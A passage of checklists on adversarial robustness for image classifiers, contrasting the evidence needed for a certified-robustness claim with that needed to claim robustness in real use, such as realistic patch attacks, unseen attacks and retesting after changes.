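- the time limit, and the share of pictures left undecided
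- the probability of a false certificate, if the method uses sampling
- confirmation that the proof covers the program people will run, including rounding and any random choices
- evidence that the correct label stays the same within the radius

"It is robust in use" is a claim about a whole system and its surroundings. It needs:

- pictures from the place where the system will operate, with results for each important class
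- attacks that a real opponent could carry out, including patches and background edits if they are possible there
- attacks that the designers did not use in training
- labels confirmed by people wherever the changes are large
- a test of what happens when the classifier declines or makes a mistake
- new tests after every change to the system and whenever a stronger attack appears
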